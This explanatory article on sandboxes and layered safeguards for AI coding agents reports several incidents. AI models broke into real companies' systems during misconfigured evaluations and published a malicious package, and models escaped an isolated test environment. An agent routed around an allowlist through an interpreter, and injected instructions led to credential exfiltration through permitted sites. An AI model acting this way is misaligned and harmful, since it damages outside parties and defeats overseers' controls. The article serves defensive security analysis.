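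Anthropic's sandbox software once failed to properly enforce a block on all network access, though such a block is simple in principle. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that the failure occurred when a policy listed no permitted domains. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16, in December 2025. In 2026, a researcher reported another flaw in Claude Code's network filter. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before receiving the report, but it hadn't published a separate security advisory, so users of older versions could easily have missed it.

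Anthropic also documents a limit that it hasn't fixed. The filter allows or blocks a connection based on the name of the site a program requests, and normally doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox might reach a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic suggests that companies worried about this use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Anthropic says that the hypervisor, gVisor and the other widely used isolation software in its products have been dependable, and that the part that broke was its own custom proxy. Well-funded attackers have tested the older software for years. A filter that a company builds itself has had none of that testing, so the company should expect it to fail first.

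### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

A sandbox can also fail because nobody checked that it was on. Anthropic regularly tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a piece of information. In the tests that went wrong, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

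In seven runs, involving four models, Claude broke into real systems belonging to other organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. This happened in four runs, which reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so that it was available.
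- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the break-ins until late July, about six months after the earliest incident. The search began only because OpenAI had disclosed an escape of its own. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs, then discovered that it had missed a set of runs that included the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The two affected organizations it could reach in July hadn't noticed them either.

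Fixing this problem doesn't require any advance in AI. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them could have exposed the problem sooner. It has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual security filters. One basic check is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox and confirm that it can't reach an outside server. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code includes such a test for users.

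In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The later finding matters for training, but both accounts give the same reason to check that environments are offline.

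In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the test environment was isolated. Its models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No configuration check would have caught the flaw. This is the clearest case from 2026 of AI models breaking a boundary that was in place, and it suggests that a sandbox tested against ordinary programs may not contain a capable model that is trying to escape.

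### Settings that switch the sandbox off

Some of the largest gaps are in the manuals. Codex has a full-access mode that removes the file and network limits, and OpenAI says people should use it only when they want Codex to act with full access. Claude Code has several narrower exceptions, and some of them apply without the user choosing them:

- If the sandbox can't start, for instance because some software is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it.
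- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. The user or a classifier normally decides, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the second attempt.
- Users can list commands that always run outside. If Claude can edit a file that one of these commands acts on, it may be able to run its own code without any limits.

Anthropic provides settings that close the first two gaps, and an administrator can enforce them across a company. Before version 2.1.285, however, a project's own settings file could turn the second attempt back on after a user had turned it off, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project could have had a weaker sandbox than the one they had chosen.

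These exceptions exist because sandboxes break ordinary work. The container tool Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to databases. People also remove protection when the alternative is tedious. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. The sandbox gave them a reasonable option in between. That probably improved safety more than another warning about full access would have.

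Users can judge such trade-offs only if vendors explain them. Willison (2026) complains that it is hard to know how far to trust sandboxes because companies rarely document them thoroughly, and praises Anthropic's overview as an exception.

### One secret and one permitted website

Even a sandbox with no flaws and no exceptions permits some things, and an agent can misuse those. Consider a small company whose coding agent fixes bugs. It can read the developer's home folder, which contains the password for the company's cloud storage. It can reach one website, a public bug tracker, where it reads reports and posts replies. Someone files a report that contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it:

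1. The agent opens the password file. The file rules permit this, because the file is in the home folder.
2. It includes the password in a reply on the bug tracker. The network rules permit this, because the tracker is on the list.
3. The person who filed the report reads the reply, and now has the password.

The sandbox worked as configured. One rule limits which files the agent may read and another limits which sites it may contact, but neither controls which data may go to which site. If an agent can read *s* secrets and send data to *w* websites, it could leak a secret in *s* × *w* ways. With five secrets and four websites, there are 20. Removing one website eliminates five of them, and removing one secret eliminates four.

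Claude Cowork had a very similar failure. Its sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic says "the sandbox worked perfectly", even though the data got out. It now assumes that allowing a site allows everything the site offers. To fix the flaw, it added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own login token, so an attacker's account no longer works.

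The company with the bug tracker can't copy that repair exactly, because the agent's reply goes out under the agent's own account. The simplest fix is to make the password file unreadable to the agent, which doesn't need cloud storage to fix bugs. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt whose steps included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a model trained to follow its user was unlikely to refuse. Blocking Claude's access to either the credentials file or the server would have kept the credentials from being sent.

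The agent does need one secret, the token that logs it in to the bug tracker, but the sandbox can hide that from it too. With Claude Code's masking feature, commands receive only a placeholder, and the proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real token when a request leaves for an approved site. The developer should name the one site that may receive the token, because the proxy otherwise inserts it in requests to every permitted site. Masking is useful because, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains, any program in the sandbox can copy a token stored there, and a thief can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped.

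Codex's cloud version can use the network and any stored secrets while it sets up a project. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access unless the developer enables it. This works when the developer knows in advance what a job requires, but an agent that has to post replies needs both its login and the network while it works.

None of these measures stops the agent from misusing the access it has. With the token masked, it can't steal the login to the bug tracker, but it can still close every report or post the company's unreleased source code in a reply. The company can prevent the agent from closing reports by giving it an account that can only post, but to keep source code out of the replies, it would have to review what each one says.

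The same applies inside the project folder, where the agent may delete a colleague's only copy of a file. Cowork partly addresses this by letting users share a folder so that Claude can read and change files but not delete them. A backup the agent can't reach is safer, because it also covers files the agent has overwritten.

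## Whether several layers fail together

A backup matters only after every earlier protection has failed to stop a deletion. Most teams use several: a trained model, a filter on its commands, a person who approves the risky ones, and a sandbox around whatever runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual defense-in-depth advice to combine independent controls that cover one another's failures. This advice depends on the controls being independent, and researchers have only recently begun to measure whether the layers around a language model are.

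### Two layers that miss 5% each

Suppose a command filter and a reviewer each miss 5% of attacks. If the reviewer is as likely to miss attacks that got past the filter as any others, 0.25% of attacks (5% of 5%) get past both. If the reviewer misses half of the attacks that get past the filter, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. At worst, the two miss the same attacks, and the reviewer catches nothing that the filter missed.

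Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example, a correlation of about 0.47 produces the 2.5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.73%, nearly three times the independent figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated layer is still useful if it blocks anything the other lets through.

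Layers can fail together without having any parts in common. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and both layers catch all of them, while each layer independently misses half of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 5% of all attacks, but both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 2.5% of all attacks. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets through 25% of the time.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the wrong answer when the protections aren't backups for each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a hijacked agent without network isolation could send out secret files, and one without file isolation could escape the sandbox and reach the network. If either failure is enough and each occurs independently 5% of the time, an attack succeeds 9.75% of the time.

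### What makes failures coincide

Many teams have one model write code and another session of the same model review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the two sessions share blind spots and together will miss nearly as much as either would alone. This is a hypothesis, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports it indirectly by finding that different models' errors are correlated, more so if the models share a developer or base architecture. The correlation is also higher for more accurate models, so a buyer who picks the two most accurate may get two with similar weaknesses.

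In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's top model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its difference from Claude. A cheaper outside model did no better than same-model review.

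The same untrusted text can also defeat two layers at once, which was Red Hat's objection to using a second model as the checker. To reduce this risk in Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out file contents, web pages and the agent's own explanations because they could mislead the classifier. A separate detector screens what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it cancels.

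An agent's memory can carry a failure from one task to the next. In the 2026 study *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, one agent always refused a particular attack. Once its memory contained an earlier successful attack, the same attack worked 35% of the time, until the researchers added a warning label to the remembered text. In two other agents running the same model, the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time from the start, which is a good reason not to assume that one product's refusal rate applies to another.

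An ordinary settings file can also disable several layers at once. In Claude Code, a single rule that allows a command can remove both the approval prompt and, on a second attempt, the sandbox. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that many of those rules allowed a programming-language interpreter, which can do almost anything.

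*The Same Zero* (2026) describes an accidental example of shared state. In one experiment, a gate stored the targets users had approved in memory that several test runs shared. The attackers' goals got into that memory, so the gate approved the attackers' targets, which made the run invalid.

### Rules and models in combination

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between layers using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

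| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result:

*n* = ln(share missed by all) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two models, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, about 1.3, so the extra model added roughly a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and patterns plus a model to 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing models from different companies helped little. Some actions were hard for all the models, as in the example of easy and hard attacks, and this accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess overlap between models, depending on the method.

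A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value in the combined system. Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the combined system caught nothing new, because other layers already stopped the actions that the new rules caught.

These results favour combining ordinary code with models, but they come from a fixed set of actions, with no attacker adapting to the layers. On unfamiliar material, the patterns missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked. Yang found no detectable link between pattern failures and model failures, but the margins of error were wide, so the data can't prove that the two fail independently.

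The evidence is less clear for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tried 47 attack scenarios on the agent with six models, then repeated them with an added layer. That layer combined an allowlist, risk patterns, a check of the command's intent and a sandbox rule, and held risky commands for human approval.

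| Model | Attacks the agent let through | Of these, stopped by the added layer | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 4 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 15 | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 24 | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39 | 1 | 19.1% |

The same layer caught half of what got past Claude and one in 39 of what got past DeepSeek. An estimate of its value based on Claude would have been far too high for DeepSeek. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since GPT 5.3 Codex behaved differently between the two rounds on at least one scenario. Shan and colleagues didn't test human approvers or measure how often the added layer blocked legitimate work. The layer's pattern matching took under 50 milliseconds per command, while the model took two to five seconds to respond.

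### One protection at a time

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched individual protections on and off in up to six coding agents, all running the same model. The agents had legitimate tasks, but the project files, tools and services they used contained malicious instructions. The table gives the share of checks that found a harmful effect and the share that found the requested work done properly.

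| Protection | Harmful effects, off → on | Work done, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a reviewing model | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
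| Prompt-injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Zhu and colleagues tested each protection on different tasks, so the table's rows can't be used to rank the protections. The averages also hide large differences between products. Limiting file locations cut harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but made no difference in Claude Code, where the rate stayed at 97.5%. The tests changed one setting at a time, so the table doesn't show how much two protections overlap. Multiplying the figures from different rows would repeat the mistake of assuming that protections fail independently.

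It does show how strictness reduces the amount of work completed. Nearly all the work lost to network isolation involved steps that needed the network. *The Same Zero* reports a similar result for a gate that allowed an action only if its target appeared in the user's request. Only three of 20 travel tasks named their targets, and the completion rate fell to 66.6%.

Adding layers increases false alarms. Five independent layers that each block 5% of harmless actions would together block about 23%. The true figure can be higher than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around a small, older chat model and expected the combination to reject 60% of harmless prompts, but it rejected 83%.

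### People who approve almost everything

The last layer in many stacks is a person, so their measured safety depends on what that person does. One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the human stops all 47 and 9.8% if the human approves them all.

Anthropic once reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its newer figure is 97%. Chen and Lin argue that at such rates the ask tier works almost like an allowlist, so the main barrier is the denylist, which is usually full of gaps. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

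A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

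The published counts also show how far the two kinds of reviewer overlap:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which suggests that commands that look harmless to a model tend to look harmless to people too.

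Layers can also strengthen one another. Anthropic saw permission requests drop 84% with Claude Code's sandbox, which should also help people stay attentive if the study's pattern holds in real work. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often, a form of supervision that approval rates don't measure.

### Errors of the auto mode classifier

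If people review actions poorly, replacing them with a model is an easy decision for routine work. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick check on each action, then a slower check on only the actions the first one flags. It still makes mistakes, and Anthropic published the error rates for each stage.

| Test set | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
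| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to steal data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Here the extra stage makes the system miss more, because Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Anthropic accepted this to avoid constant interruptions. The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Later work with the testing company Apollo Research reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that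 the earlier version had caught.

A separate problem is that a classifier may not check every action. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have stopped them.

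Tests with and without the reviewer suggest that it helps most when the agent's own resistance is weak. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, found that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's newest models failed so rarely without any safeguards (0.09% on average) that the tests could hardly measure what auto mode added.

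### When a filter makes people careless

A weak filter could lower total safety if people trusted it and reviewed commands less carefully. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous commands, so 20% get through. The company then adds a filter that catches half of all dangerous commands. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 50% of the rest, 25% get through, which is more than before the filter was added. If people stop reviewing entirely, the filter lowers safety whenever it catches fewer dangerous commands than they did.

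By that test, the testers in Anthropic's study had little protection to lose. A filter that caught 14% of dangerous commands would have stopped as many as they did, even if they had then approved everything. A specialist who checks every change to a bank's production systems has much more protection to lose. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve each action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

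There is little evidence that people pay less attention because they trust another layer. Anthropic's study shows only that attention falls as requests pile up. Anthropic has suggested that its original prompts might have had the opposite of their intended effect, but this is an opinion. The user study by Perry and colleagues is more relevant because it found overconfidence, but it tested a coding assistant, not a filter. None of this work compares the total harm with and without a weak filter.

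Developers sometimes deliberately relax one safeguard when they strengthen another. Anthropic, for example, designs its tighter sandboxes partly so that agents can run without approval for each action. The sandbox then replaces human review, so a risk estimate that still counts both as safeguards is wrong.

Comparisons from real use are encouraging but hard to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and users who chose auto mode may have differed from the rest in other ways.

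### What cheap layers still stop

Skilled attackers can break a stack of safeguards one layer at a time, as McKenzie and colleagues did in work cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed.

Most failures don't involve anyone trying to get around the defenses. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, denylists almost eliminated the harmful effects, although Chen and Lin found that most denylists have gaps. The malicious instructions presented deleting a table or copying a secret key as a routine step, and the agents usually didn't try to get around a block. With denylists in place, the share of work done properly rose by about five percentage points, partly because copying the key would have spoiled the agents' reports.

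In one exception, on a task that tested allowlists, Qwen Code blocked the agent from running a malicious checking program directly, but in one run the agent then started it through an interpreter that the list permitted. The agent did not need to run the program, and in another run it finished the same job without it.

Even a very poor layer can catch a few dangerous actions that other layers miss. Yang tested a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own. When Yang added it to each of four groups of three models, it caught a total of nine actions that the models had let through, with only outright blocks counted as catches. If a team can run such a list in a few hundredths of a second per command, with few false alarms, there is little reason to leave the list out.
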